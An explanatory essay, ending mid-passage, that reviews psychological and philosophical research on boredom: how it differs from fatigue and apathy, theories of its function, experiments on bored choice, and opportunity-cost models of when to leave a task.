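# Boredom as a signal to explore and to seek meaningful goals

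## What boredom is and how it differs from fatigue, apathy and frustration

Boredom is the passing, unpleasant experience of wanting to be engaged in something and failing to be. Researchers paid it little attention for a long time. Andreas Elpidorou's *The Bored Mind is a Guiding Mind* cites counts of less than one paper a year on average between 1926 and 1980, compared with 326 in 2015 alone. Researchers still don't agree on a definition. Some psychologists trace boredom to a loss of meaning, some to the body's level of arousal, and some to a failure of attention. Others, including Elpidorou, a philosopher, hold that boredom signals that the present activity is unsatisfying and pushes a person to look for something better. If they are right, a mind that could never be bored would lack something useful. People also say "bored" when they are tired, listless or annoyed, but these are different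 states.

A clerk has to spend an hour checking forms that are all alike and nearly all correct. She slept well, has no grudge against her employer, and finds the work easy. After fifteen minutes, she notices that she has read the same line three times. Time seems to pass very slowly. She shifts in her chair and wishes she were doing something else, though she might not be able to say what. Psychologists call this experience "state boredom" to distinguish it from "trait boredom" or "boredom proneness", the lasting tendency to get bored.

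### The components of the state

Theories mostly agree that boredom, like the clerk's hour, is unpleasant. In *Boredom and Cognitive Engagement*, Elpidorou notes that people describe boredom as both apathetic and agitated, and that one episode can swing between the two. Chin and colleagues (2017) collected 1.1 million reports of mood and activity from almost 4,000 people and found that boredom often occurred with loneliness, anger, sadness and worry.

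The clerk's attention also wanders. Researchers do not know whether mind wandering causes boredom, results from it, or both. People's minds can also wander without their being bored. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, point out that someone idly fantasising about winning the lottery makes no effort but is still cognitively engaged, meaning that the fantasy occupies their mental capacities. The clerk lacks this engagement, and trying harder may or may not produce it.

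Time seems to pass slowly when people are bored, and London and Monello (1974) found that this sense of slow time can also produce boredom. They had people work at a task for twenty minutes in front of a rigged clock. For some the clock showed that ten minutes had passed, for others thirty, and the people who saw ten reported more boredom. Elpidorou connects this with a standard model of time perception, in which a mental pacemaker gives off pulses and people judge how long something lasted by how many they have counted. A dull task leaves attention free for counting, so people count more pulses and the time feels longer.

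Researchers disagree about how boredom affects the body. In one experiment that Danckert and colleagues describe, people watched a video of two men hanging up laundry. Compared with a sad mood, boredom came with a faster heartbeat, lower skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and more cortisol, a stress hormone. A second team also found lower skin conductance, but in their study heart rate was lower during boredom than during the other conditions, pain and surprise, which would make almost any state look calm by comparison.

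Danckert and colleagues suspect that boredom involves both low and high arousal at different moments. Someone doing a tax return might start out under-stimulated, drink coffee to help her concentrate, and grow irritable when that fails. She may be equally bored throughout. When they had people read a passage about the properties of soil, reports of sleepiness and restlessness both rose sharply. This fits the idea, although self-reported sleepiness is an indirect measure of arousal.

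The last component is the wish to be doing something else. Elpidorou calls its content "thin". It pushes a person to do something different without specifying what. This is why the clerk has no answer for her colleague, and why bored people do such different things, some of them harmful.

### Boredom proneness

Elpidorou lists four formal differences between boredom as a state and boredom as a trait. An episode of boredom lasts for seconds, minutes or perhaps hours, while the trait can last for years. An episode is also continuous, so a clerk who is bored from 9:00 to 9:04 and again from 9:10 to 9:15 has been bored twice, whereas a boredom-prone person remains so even while absorbed in something. We can detect an episode while it is happening, but we have to infer the trait. Finally, a change of situation can start or end an episode, but one dull meeting does not make a person boredom-prone.

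Researchers usually measure the trait with the Boredom Proneness Scale, 28 statements such as "It is easy for me to concentrate on my activities" that people rate from 1 to 7. *The Nature and Value of Boredom* (Elpidorou) reports that measures of the trait correlate only weakly with state boredom. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trait Boredom as a Lack of Agency* (Gorelik, 2024) argues that the trait has no agreed definition and that existing measures of it lack validity. It is also unclear whether a high scorer gets bored unusually often or copes badly once bored. Findings about boredom-prone people, including the many that link the trait to harm, therefore do not automatically apply to the clerk and her forms.

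### Neighbouring states

Fatigue can make it hard to concentrate, as boredom can, but *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) centres fatigue on a sense of effort or depletion and says that it commonly moves people to rest. If the clerk had instead spent eleven hours on a fraud case that gripped her, she would also be unable to concentrate by the end, but she would want to sleep. The clerk with the identical forms is already rested, so rest does not help her. The two states can occur together, and people's reports may not separate them cleanly, as with the sleepy readers of the soil passage.

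Elpidorou argues that frustration pushes a person to keep working at an obstacle, while boredom pushes her to leave the task. If the software fails to save the forms, the frustrated clerk tries again, restarts the machine, and tries again. Elpidorou prefers this distinction to the customary one, which treats boredom as a low-arousal state and frustration as a high-arousal one, because bored people are often agitated. Struk and colleagues (2021) found frustration only where people felt they had little control, but boredom where they felt they had either little or a lot. An earlier experiment illustrates boredom when people have a lot of control. People played rock, paper, scissors against a computer, and those who won every round reported the most boredom.

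Van Tilburg and Igou (2012), in *On boredom*, examined how the feelings and thoughts of bored people differ from those of people who are sad, angry or frustrated. In the first of their four studies, boredom differed from the other three emotions in that it made people feel unchallenged and think that the situation and their own actions were meaningless. The second and third studies linked this combination to boredom proneness and to episodes of boredom. In the fourth, manipulating features of the context affected boredom but not anger, sadness or frustration, which is better evidence that boredom is a separate emotion than a correlation would be.

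Apathy looks more like boredom from the outside. A bored clerk and an apathetic colleague may both sit slumped and silent, but the bored clerk still wants to be engaged and would accept a novel if somebody offered her one. Her colleague has lost that wish. He doesn't care whether he checks his forms, and he would shrug at a novel or an afternoon off. Boredom also differs from loss of pleasure, which clinicians call anhedonia. A woman with anhedonia may go to hear music she used to love and feel nothing, whereas the bored clerk would enjoy the concert.

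Goldberg (2008), in *Establishing the Construct of Boredom as Distinct From Apathy, Anhedonia and Depression*, tested whether boredom can be distinguished from the other three states in people's questionnaire answers. She surveyed 823 undergraduates at two Canadian universities and analysed their answers with structural equation modelling. This method treats each state as a hidden quantity measured by several questionnaires, and estimates the correlations between those quantities after correcting for random error in the answers. Boredom correlated at 0.27 with apathy, 0.38 with anhedonia and 0.72 with depression, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When Goldberg forced the model to treat boredom and depression as perfectly correlated, it fit the data far worse, with chi-square, a measure of misfit, rising from 259 to 536. She and three colleagues published the same conclusion, that boredom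 is distinct from the other three states, in 2011, in the article that later writers on boredom cite.

The low figure for apathy supports the contrast between the two clerks well. The evidence that boredom is separate from depression is weaker than it sounds. A correlation of 0.72 means that boredom and depression share about half of their variation, and with 823 people it is not hard to show that a correlation is below 1. Part of the overlap may come from the questionnaires, since the boredom and depression scales both include questions about concentration, for instance. Similarly, one of the three parts of the apathy measure, with items like "I get things done during the day", turned out to measure boredom as well.

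Goldberg's study is also more about boredom as a trait than about the passing state the clerk is in, because two of its three boredom questionnaires cover how people usually are and how well they cope with boredom, and only one covers how they feel at the moment. Gurrieri and colleagues object more broadly that the evidence for separating boredom from similar states comes largely from a small number of studies that used people's own reports, taken at one point in time.

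Neither Goldberg nor Van Tilburg and Igou tested curiosity, so the distinction between curiosity and boredom is based only on description. Both can draw a person away from what she is doing, but curiosity is directed at something specific, while the wish in boredom is not. If a bored clerk spots the same odd signature on forms from four different towns, she wants to know whose it is, and she may well stop being bored at that moment.

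### Failure of attention, or role in the mind

Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012), in *The Unengaged Mind*, define boredom by what goes wrong with attention. For them it is an aversive state that occurs under three conditions:

- a person cannot engage her attention with the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would require;
- she is focused on the fact that she cannot;
- she puts her discomfort down to her surroundings.

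*I'm Bored!*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for general readers, illustrates the definition with a doctor's waiting room, where the magazines are dull and time seems to pass slowly. The clerk also meets the definition if she blames the forms for her trouble concentrating. This third condition, that the person blames their surroundings, is a bit odd. A clerk who thinks "the forms are fine, it's me, I can't concentrate today" is not bored under the definition, but it is hard to believe that she is in a different state.

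Elpidorou's functional theory defines boredom by its role in the mind. Boredom sets in when a person perceives that her cognitive engagement is unsatisfactory, and it works to restore satisfactory engagement. Engagement is satisfactory if she is able to pay attention and finds the mental effort of doing so acceptable. Boredom can therefore come from a failure of attention, but a clerk who catches every error without a lapse can also be bored because she thinks the effort is not worth it.

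Part of that judgement is about *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative she gives up by carrying on. A good novel on her desk may make the forms more boring, though the forms haven't changed. The theory counts her sense that time is dragging and her racing or sluggish heart as parts of boredom because they help to move her from the unsatisfying state towards a better one.

Elpidorou says that a completely apathetic kind of boredom, with no motivation left in it, would refute the theory that boredom always involves a push to change. The psychoanalyst Ralph Greenson may have described such a kind in 1953, when he distinguished agitated from apathetic boredom on the basis of one patient. Researchers still use the distinction, but Danckert and colleagues reply that Greenson's apathetic boredom is simply apathy. They may be right, and Goldberg's low correlation supports this. But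 if defenders of the theory relabel every such case as apathy, the theory becomes true by definition and no case could count against it. Testing it requires an independent way of telling whether a person is bored.

The two definitions differ on whether a being with no feelings could be bored. For Eastwood and colleagues, boredom is aversive, so a being that finds nothing unpleasant cannot be bored. Elpidorou identifies boredom with its role, not with the brain process that plays that role in humans, just as a chair can be wood, metal or plastic as long as it serves for sitting. He concludes that boredom can occur in animals and "even in machines". He also requires a need or desire for more than the situation gives, so a program that switches tasks on a timer would not qualify.

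It is unclear from Elpidorou's theory whether the program would also have to find the shortfall unpleasant. He says that a perception or judgement can trigger boredom as well as a feeling can, which suggests that it would not. But he also says that the unpleasantness helps to drive the person out of the situation, and *The Nature and Value of Boredom* describes boredom as a felt experience. The same chapter distinguishes a strong functional view, on which boredom is the function itself, from a weak one, on which boredom is a state that has the function. On the strong view, an unfeeling being could be bored if something else in it had the effect that unpleasantness has in humans. On the weak view, such a being might have a mechanism with the same use as boredom and still not be bored. Elpidorou relies only on the weak view when he discusses the value of boredom, which seems wise, because one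 can then ask what the mechanism is good for without first settling who can feel.

The same question arises for an *emulation*, a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. An emulation of the clerk would presumably lose its place in the forms and look for a way to stop working on them. Under the strong functional view, this behaviour and the unmet need behind it would be enough to make the emulation bored, while the attentional definition would also require it to suffer.

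Boredom is supposed to bring about a switch from *exploitation* to *exploration*. Exploitation is taking an option already known to be rewarding, and exploration is trying other options to learn whether they are more rewarding. The clerk exploits while she sticks to her forms for a sure wage, and explores when she goes down to the archive to look for more interesting work. *Same Same but Different*, a chapter on the definition of boredom, proposes that boredom evolved to drive exploration, and that it occurs once a person has minimised her "reward prediction error", the gap between the reward she expects and the reward she gets. The clerk has done this by the fortieth form, when she knows exactly what the forty-first will bring.

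## Boredom as a signal to leave one activity and look for another

The clerk could calmly note that the next form will be like the last and carry on, or calmly stop. Instead she feels bad. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that the bad feeling is useful, because it gets people to drop a goal that no longer benefits them and take up another. Elpidorou came to a similar view after a wider review of the research. Their combined case has four premises:

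- A person has limited time and attention, so what she spends on one activity she cannot spend on another.
- Activities lose value as they continue.
- Without something to prompt her to stop, she would often stay too long.
- Boredom has the features that such a prompt needs.

If all four premises are true, boredom is probably that prompt, though something else could have the same effect. Some of the premises are also less certain than others.

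### How well the premises hold up

An hour the clerk spends on forms is an hour not spent in the archive. Elpidorou supports this point with experiments in which people who had exerted self-control on one task did worse on the next, as if they had used up a store of mental energy. This is poor support. Wolff, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), in *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise Behavior*, report null results, signs of publication bias and many unpublished studies in that field. They also suspect that boredom distorted the experiments, since the "easy" comparison tasks were often very dull. The argument doesn't depend on a store of energy, only on the clerk being unable to do two things at once.

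It is harder to say in what sense activities lose value. Bench and Lench start from the finding that emotions fade. A couple on honeymoon are very happy at first, then less so, until they get bored with lounging around and talking only to each other, and go back to work. Even a skydiver's terror can fade enough for her to notice the view. Bench and Lench treat this fading as a sign that persisting now brings less benefit, because the person is no longer succeeding or failing at the same rate.

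This is a strong premise. The clerk's fortieth form is worth as much to her employer as her first, and the error she is supposed to catch may be on the fiftieth. Elpidorou says more cautiously that boredom signifies a lack of interest, not a lack of importance, so people sometimes have to put up with it. The premise is safest for activities where each further minute brings less, like rereading a file or picking berries from one bush.

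Bench and Lench go through the other emotions to show that people need a prompt to stop. People feel happy when they achieve a goal, angry when something blocks it, anxious when it is threatened and sad when they lose it. Of these emotions, only extreme sadness might make a person give up a goal and turn to another. None of them would prompt the clerk to stop, because the clerk's work is going fine. Elpidorou adds that an organism with no way to stop wasting resources on a meaningless situation is likely to get stuck there, and will probably do worse overall than one that can stop.

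But that compares an organism that has some way of stopping with one that has none. Hunger, tiredness and curiosity interrupt people too, and the clerk could look at the clock and decide an hour is enough. Wolff and colleagues give a reason to think boredom adds something. In their working model, the sense of effort pushes people to avoid further effort, while boredom pushes them to change what they are doing. A clerk who felt only effort might keep checking the forms, but less carefully.

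Elpidorou argues that boredom has the right features by examining its components one at a time. The unpleasantness gives the clerk a reason to act, and people generally react more strongly to bad experiences than to good ones. The wish to be doing something else directs her away from the forms. Her wandering attention makes the forms easier to leave and lets alternatives come to mind. Elpidorou calls boredom "self-effacing" because when it works, it leads her to something engaging, which removes the cause of the boredom and ends it.

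Findings on arousal give the weakest support to the idea that boredom signals people to change activities. Bench and Lench predicted that boredom would raise arousal to ready the body for action, and they suggest that researchers who found low arousal had mistaken apathy for boredom. Elpidorou objects that this ignores more than half of the findings. But he holds that low arousal helps a person disengage and high arousal helps her pursue something else, so either result would fit his account. Mind wandering is also ambiguous evidence, because a clerk who daydreams may think of a better job or may get just enough relief to stay at her desk all afternoon.

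Bench and Lench also disagree with Elpidorou about where boredom pushes people. Bench and Lench think it pushes them towards anything that differs from their present state, even something unpleasant or risky. They think this can be useful, because nobody knows what is across a dangerous river until somebody crosses it. Elpidorou thinks bored people want something interesting or meaningful rather than change for its own sake, so a second pile of dull forms would not help. Both views imply that a mind without boredom would lack a push to leave an activity, but Elpidorou's also implies that it would lack some help in telling whether the next activity was better.

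### Boredom as part of a feedback loop

Neither version explains how a mind detects when it is time to move on. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) proposes a mechanism that monitors the actual level of cognitive engagement and compares it with a desired level.

Boredom works rather like a thermostat. The clerk wants a certain range of engagement from the next hour, and as she works, her mind keeps comparing how engaged she is with that range. If she falls outside it, she feels bored, and the feeling pushes her to act. She might turn the forms into a race against the clock, or go down to the archive. The boredom stops once she is back within the range.

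Danckert and Elpidorou call the range a "Goldilocks zone" because a person can fall below or above it. Westgate and Wilson (2018) gave people an air traffic control task at different levels of difficulty, and boredom was highest when the task was very easy or very hard. The desired level also depends on what a person wants. Someone who wants a quiet hour on the beach with a detective novel doesn't need to achieve anything, but a task she can already do will disappoint her when she wants to stretch her abilities.

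This gives the set-point account an advantage over the idea that boredom is simply a need for novelty. Regular family meals are not new, but they can be meaningful and need not be boring. Experimental art can be new to a visitor and still bore her because she cannot make sense of it. Danckert and Elpidorou also argue that a mind constantly searching for novelty would never benefit from what it had already found, and would also get used to novelty.

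Danckert and Elpidorou discuss an experiment that bears on the desired level of engagement. People sat in a room with nothing to do but think. For some the room was empty, while others could see things like a half-finished Lego puzzle that they were not allowed to touch. The people with the Lego reported more boredom and a stronger wish to engage with something. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that seeing the Lego raised the level of engagement people expected. But the researchers designed the experiment to test opportunity cost, which explains the result equally well, because people give up more by sitting still when there is something better to do in the room.

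Separating the two explanations would require changing people's expectations directly and then giving everyone the same task, as Danckert and Elpidorou propose. Until there are results, the account risks being circular. If the clerk's boredom is the only sign that she has fallen below her desired level, saying that she is bored because she has fallen below it explains nothing.

*Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, including Danckert and Elpidorou, 2025) compares the loop to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other variables within safe limits. Its main addition is *allostasis*. Unlike a homeostatic system, which reacts after something has gone wrong, an allostatic system predicts problems and can also change its own target.

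If the clerk spends six months on fraud cases, for instance, she may come to expect that much engagement, and forms she once found tolerable will bore her. She can also foresee a dull afternoon and bring a radio. Trudel and colleagues use the same idea to explain boredom proneness. If someone's desired range of engagement becomes too high or too narrow, very little will fall inside it. They seek more stimulation, remain unsatisfied, and conclude that the world has nothing to offer. Alternatively, they may have an ordinary range but be bad at judging how engaged they are.

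Trudel and colleagues offer a perspective on existing research and report no new experiments. They acknowledge that the studies of difficulty assess engagement only indirectly. Nobody has measured the desired range or observed it change. They also cite the links between boredom proneness and depression, anxiety, gambling and drug use as harms of straying from the set point, like the harm to a body when its temperature drops. Those links are mostly correlations, and depression could just as well make it hard to engage with anything.

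The loop is also not specific to boredom. Trudel and colleagues list effort, anxiety and boredom as signals that a person has left her range, but they leave open how these interact. So the theory does not yet predict when a clerk with an overly difficult file will be bored and when she will be anxious. Trudel and colleagues suggest recording people's heart rate, skin conductance and pupils continuously while asking them how they feel, but one study that asked people this when their heart rate changed found no clear bodily signature for particular emotions. For now, the set-point account is useful for organising what psychologists know and for suggesting experiments, most of which they have yet to run.

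### What bored people will choose

When Bench and Lench made their argument in 2013, there were few experiments on boredom. They cite a search that found 510 articles on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety or anger, and a similar search that found 12 experimental articles on boredom. They later ran three experiments, published in 2019, to test whether bored people would choose something new even if it was unpleasant. Dolan (2025) describes these experiments in *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences*.

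In the first experiment, 55 college students looked at the same neutral pictures repeatedly and rated how bored they were. They then chose between seeing similar pictures and switching to unpleasant ones, such as cockroaches and dirty dishes. More than half switched, and the more bored students were, the more likely they were to switch. Boredom proneness made no difference. Because everyone went through the same procedure, this experiment shows only that boredom and switching were correlated.

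The second experiment did manipulate boredom. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people either to look at neutral pictures repeatedly for about twelve minutes or to see them only briefly or not at all. Both groups then chose between a new set of neutral pictures and a new set of unpleasant ones. The high-boredom group chose the unpleasant pictures more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in choices. This is the best evidence of the three, but twelve minutes of neutral pictures may have made people tired of neutral pictures in particular, which is hard to distinguish from an effect of boredom.

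In the third, 145 people looked repeatedly at either pleasant or unpleasant pictures until they were moderately bored. They then chose among four new sets, which were more positive, more negative, neutral, or similar to what they had just seen. Dolan reports that over 70 percent chose a set that differed from what they had seen, but three of the four sets differed, so people choosing at random would have done so 75 percent of the time. The direction of the choices is more informative, because people bored by pleasant pictures tended to choose more negative ones and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to choose more positive ones. There was no comparison group that wasn't bored, so we can't say how much of this was due to boredom.

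All three experiments ended with a single choice, and Bench and Lench did not check whether the new pictures relieved anyone's boredom. Boredom may therefore have led people to switch to something no less boring.

In another experiment, people made the same choice many times, which is closer to the clerk's situation. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes a task with two options, one of which came with more monotonous sensory stimulation. People came to avoid the more monotonous option, and this bias was related to how bored they said they were. The same result appeared in separate laboratory and online experiments, and the effect seemed to be specific to boredom rather than curiosity.

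Bench and Lench also predicted that boredom would make people prefer risk, but the evidence is against this, at least for risks with money. *Does boredom affect economic risk preferences* reports four studies that made people bored and measured whether they took more economic risks. In three studies with a single choice, the results ruled out even a small increase. In the fourth, which used several choices, they ruled out a small to moderate one. Bench and Lench could answer that a gamble on paper isn't much of a new experience. If so, boredom pushes people towards some kinds of change and not others, and the theory should specify which.

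### Boredom and electric shocks

The best-known experiment on this subject was designed to test whether people enjoy being alone with their thoughts, not to study boredom. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) had 55 undergraduates rate several stimuli, including a mild electric shock, then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button to receive the shock again. Of the 42 who had said they would pay money to avoid another shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one, and one man pressed the button 190 times.

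Wilson and colleagues did not manipulate boredom. Everyone sat in the same bare room, and there was no comparison group that had something to do. Andreas Eder, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg who ran follow-up experiments, told the news site PsyPost that curiosity about the shock was the main alternative explanation. Danckert and Elpidorou point out that participants had already felt the shock and said they did not want it again. This weakens the curiosity explanation but does not rule it out, because a person who knows what a shock feels like can still wonder whether it will hurt as much the second time.

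Later researchers did manipulate boredom. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, Havermans, Vancleef and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with thirty people in each. Participants watched a documentary for an hour in one session and a single clip from it, repeated for an hour, in another. They could eat chocolate in one experiment and give themselves shocks in the other. When they were bored, they ate more chocolate and also shocked themselves more often and with greater intensity. Together, the results suggest that people were trying to escape the monotony, since wanting something pleasant would explain the chocolate but not the shocks.

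Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016) tested whether any bad mood would do the same. They made some students bored and others sad, then gave them the chance to shock themselves. Jarrett (2016), in *Is monotony worse than melancholy?*, reports that boredom made students more inclined to do so, but sadness did not. The groups may also have differed in more than mood, since the sad students may have had something to hold their attention and the bored students did not. The functional theory would still predict this result, because people who are unhappy but engaged have less reason to look for something else.

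In these studies, the shock was the only change available to a bored person. *Sounds boring* describes an experiment that also offered a pleasant option. People could play the sound of either chirping birds or a screaming pig. Those the researchers had made bored played the pig more often than people in a neutral or angry mood did, while angry people played it no more often than those in a neutral mood.

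The studies by Havermans, by Nederkoorn and in *Sounds boring* therefore give better evidence about boredom than Wilson's famous study. They show fairly well that boredom can push people away from a monotonous situation even when that hurts a little. They fit Bench and Lench's idea that boredom pushes people towards anything different better than Elpidorou's idea that it pushes them towards something satisfying, since hearing a pig scream hardly seems satisfying. Elpidorou allows for this by saying that boredom does its job well only under the right conditions, and that bored people often don't know what would help. People in a bare room with a button also had few good options.

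### Signs of boredom in caged animals

If other animals also get bored, then boredom did not begin with office work or language. Mink cannot report how they feel, so Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, worked out how boredom, apathy and loss of pleasure should differ in behaviour. A bored animal should take more interest in stimuli of every kind, even unpleasant ones. An apathetic animal should take less interest in everything, and one that has lost the capacity for pleasure should lose interest mainly in things it would normally enjoy.

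Meagher and Mason tested 29 mink, 16 from plain cages and 13 from larger, more complex ones with things to do. Each mink encountered ten stimuli, some unpleasant, such as puffs of air, some rewarding, such as an object to chase, and some neither, such as a candle. The mink from plain cages approached all three kinds faster and ate more treats. These results suggest that animals lying awake and motionless in bare cages are not necessarily apathetic. Mink that spent more time lying awake also scored higher on some measures of interest, though Meagher and Mason say this finding needs replication.

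The design cleverly uses behaviour to distinguish boredom from apathy, which the functional theory must do to avoid being true by definition. The result also resembles Bench and Lench's with the cockroach pictures. But 29 animals is a small sample, and we cannot tell from the behaviour whether the mink felt anything unpleasant. A mink that had gone without stimulation but was not distressed might also be quick to investigate a candle.

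Charlotte Burn's *Bestial Boredom* (2017) reviews the wider case for boredom in animals. She argues that boredom probably helps to motivate exploration and learning, and that many animals may have the brain mechanisms it requires. She also proposes further signs of boredom. For example, a bored, understimulated animal should show drowsiness along with bouts of restlessness. Researchers could also train animals to judge intervals, then test whether time seems longer to them in monotonous surroundings. She acknowledges that biologists have barely started on this work.

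If researchers find these signs of boredom in many species, the capacity for boredom would probably be old or have evolved several times. Either would make it harder to dismiss human boredom as a product of modern life. The finding would not show what the capacity evolved for, because cages are also modern, and a wild mink seldom has the chance to be bored in the way a farmed one does.

### Whether boredom exists for this purpose

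Even if boredom pushes people out of dull activities, it may not exist for that purpose. The thumping of a heart is useful to doctors, for example, but hearts evolved to pump blood, and the sound is a by-product.

Some of the arguments for a purpose overlook this possibility. Bench and Lench infer from boredom's prevalence across individuals and cultures that it probably plays a valuable role, but a trait can be common without being valuable, as hiccups are. Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* (2025), a press article on the picture experiments, says that the findings redefine boredom as a functional emotion "with evolutionary value". The experiments cannot establish evolutionary value by recording what students choose to look at after twelve minutes of pictures of leaves and light bulbs.

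Elpidorou argues that boredom has a role in the mind now, and treats whether it also gives an adaptive advantage as a separate question. He finds an advantage plausible. An organism that can regulate itself copes better with a changing environment, one that can leave a meaningless situation wastes less, and boredom can lead to interest, which helps an organism build skills and knowledge. These are good reasons to think boredom would be useful, but they are not evidence that ancestors who got bored left more descendants than those who didn't.

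Boredom could have arisen as a by-product of natural selection for two other traits. Brains respond less and less to things that repeat, which saves effort. They also find learning rewarding, which makes animals explore. An animal with both traits would get little from a monotonous situation and would miss the reward of learning. That lack might feel bad, even if the feeling itself had never helped animals survive.

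Boredom feels bad, makes people want to leave, and frees their attention for alternatives. These effects work together well, which is some evidence that boredom has a purpose. But the by-product explanation predicts much of the same pattern, since a creature that is used to its surroundings and eager to learn will also look elsewhere. The animal studies don't settle the question either, because animals that show signs of boredom also get used to repetition and explore.

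The harm that people do when bored does not rule out the theory that boredom is useful, because a mechanism can be useful on average and still lead a student in a bare room to shock himself. Shane Bench, one of the theory's defenders, told Dolan that it does not treat boredom as good or bad, and that boredom would be an advantage in some circumstances and a disadvantage in others. But if defenders count good outcomes as boredom working and bad ones as boredom working in the wrong circumstances, no outcome could count against the theory. They need to say in advance where boredom should help, and then check whether people who get bored there do better than people who don't.

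A stronger reply is that a mind could lose something useful by losing boredom, whatever boredom evolved for. If hearts became silent, doctors would lose a way of detecting disease, even though the sound is only a by-product. Similarly, a clerk who could not be bored would lose one of the things that makes her leave the forms. Whether she would be worse off depends on what else could make her stop, such as tiredness, a plan for the day, or a colleague at the door.

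The origin of boredom affects what else would change if someone removed it. If boredom is a separate mechanism, removing it might leave the rest of the mind much the same. If it is a by-product of getting used to things and enjoying learning, a mind that never got bored might also have to be one that never got used to repeated tasks or no longer cared to learn.

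## Boredom and the choice between a known reward and a search for a better one

Boredom that makes the clerk leave her forms helps her only if it comes at about the right time. She would spend her day starting again if she left every task too early, and would get little from her last hour if she left too late. Ecologists studied this problem in animals before psychologists applied it to boredom. A bird finds berries more and more slowly as it strips a bush, but it eats nothing while it flies to the next one.

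### When it pays to leave

Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, is the standard solution to the problem of when a bird should leave one berry bush for another. The bird should leave when the rate at which it finds berries drops to the best average rate it could get over the whole trip, including the time spent flying between bushes. If it stays longer, it finds fewer berries per minute than that average.

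Suppose a task yields 10 points in its first minute and 20 percent less in each later minute, and reaching a fresh task of the same kind takes 2 minutes.

| Minutes spent on each task | Points from the task | Average points per minute, including the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 3.72 |

Leaving after 4 minutes gives the best average, about 4.9 points a minute or 295 points an hour. A person who never leaves gets about 50 points in the hour, because the sum 10 + 8 + 6.4 + ... never exceeds 50. The theorem gives the same leaving time without the table, because the fourth minute brings 5.1 points, which is above the average of 4.9, and the fifth would bring only 4.1.

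The right moment to leave depends on what else is available. If the move took 10 minutes instead of 2, the best time to leave would be after 7 minutes. With the 2-minute move, leaving after 3 or 5 minutes loses less than 3 percent of the points, while staying for 10 loses about a quarter. So a signal that comes at roughly the right time would be nearly as good as an exact one.

A program could do this calculation and move on after 4 minutes without feeling anything. The theorem explains why an agent needs some way of deciding when to leave, but not why that process should be unpleasant. It also doesn't fit the clerk very well. Her forms, unlike the berries, keep their value, so if only pay mattered and no other job paid better, she should never leave.

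### Boredom as a sign of rising opportunity cost

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, asked why some mental tasks feel unpleasant and why people get worse at them the longer they continue. They proposed that the feeling reflects the mind's estimate of the task's benefits and drawbacks. An older explanation was that the work uses up a physical resource.

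The main drawback of continuing an activity is its opportunity cost, the value of the alternatives given up, since a person can do only a few things at once. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) summarise the account that the value of continuing generally falls with time while the value of the alternatives rises. Boredom is one of the signals that continuing now means giving up more, and it leads people to shift their attention elsewhere.

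The resource in the resource explanation is hard to identify. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that glucose is the usual candidate, but that vision is among the brain's heaviest uses of glucose. If glucose were the resource, recognising faces should tire people more than multi-digit arithmetic does, and everyday experience suggests the opposite.

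Drody and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also counts against the idea that people run out of a mental resource. People did a long attention task and could switch on an unrelated video lecture whenever they liked. About 18 percent had the video on at the start and 37 percent by the end. Meanwhile, their boredom rose, and their effort and accuracy fell. If they had run out of a resource, they should have been less willing to take on a second activity. A tired person might find a video restful, though, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue.

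A second experiment, by Tam and Inzlicht, changed what people thought they were missing. Everyone spent one phase switching freely between videos and another watching a single video. Those who switched freely first were more bored during the single video than those who started with it. The opportunity-cost account predicts this, but these people had also been watching videos for longer by then, which could have bored them anyway.

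Drody and colleagues tested whether making a task more valuable would keep people on it. Students watched a stream of letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one before. They could also play a TED talk on the same screen. The researchers told half the students they could go home early if they did well. They analysed data from 157 people in an earlier laboratory study and 284 in a new online one.

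In both studies, the groups motivated by the promise caught more of the matching letters, and their accuracy fell more slowly. Drody and colleagues also report that these groups' use of the video rose more slowly, but their statistical model showed no significant rise in the unmotivated groups, so it is safer to say only that the trends differed. The promise seems to have kept motivated people in the online study working even though they found the task no more interesting or enjoyable than the others did. The results support the idea that people weigh costs and benefits, but Drody and colleagues didn't measure boredom, so the results don't show whether boredom is the mechanism.

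### Fatigue and boredom as two different estimates

Agrawal and colleagues think the opportunity-cost account is broadly right but incomplete. A full version has to specify the alternatives and explain why their value changes over time.

In one model, an agent can do only one thing at a time and has to earn as much reward as possible in the long run. At any moment it can take a reward it already knows how to get, or give up some of that reward to learn something that will help it later, either by stopping to think or by trying something else. In the model, fatigue tracks the value of stopping to think, and boredom tracks the value of trying something else.

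Thinking can help even when it adds no new facts. Someone who knows all the rules of chess still has to work out which moves are good. Agrawal and colleagues base this part of the model on a finding about rats. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire when the rat is in particular places. When the rat stops to rest, the same cells often fire in sequence, as if it were running along a route. This "replay" rarely happens while the rat is running, so the rat has to stop acting to think.

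The benefit of replaying one step of a task is the product of two quantities. The *gain* is how much better the agent will choose at that step afterwards, and the *need* is how often it expects to be there again. Against this, Agrawal and colleagues set the reward the agent delays by thinking:

net value of thinking = γ^τ × B − (1 − γ^τ) × V

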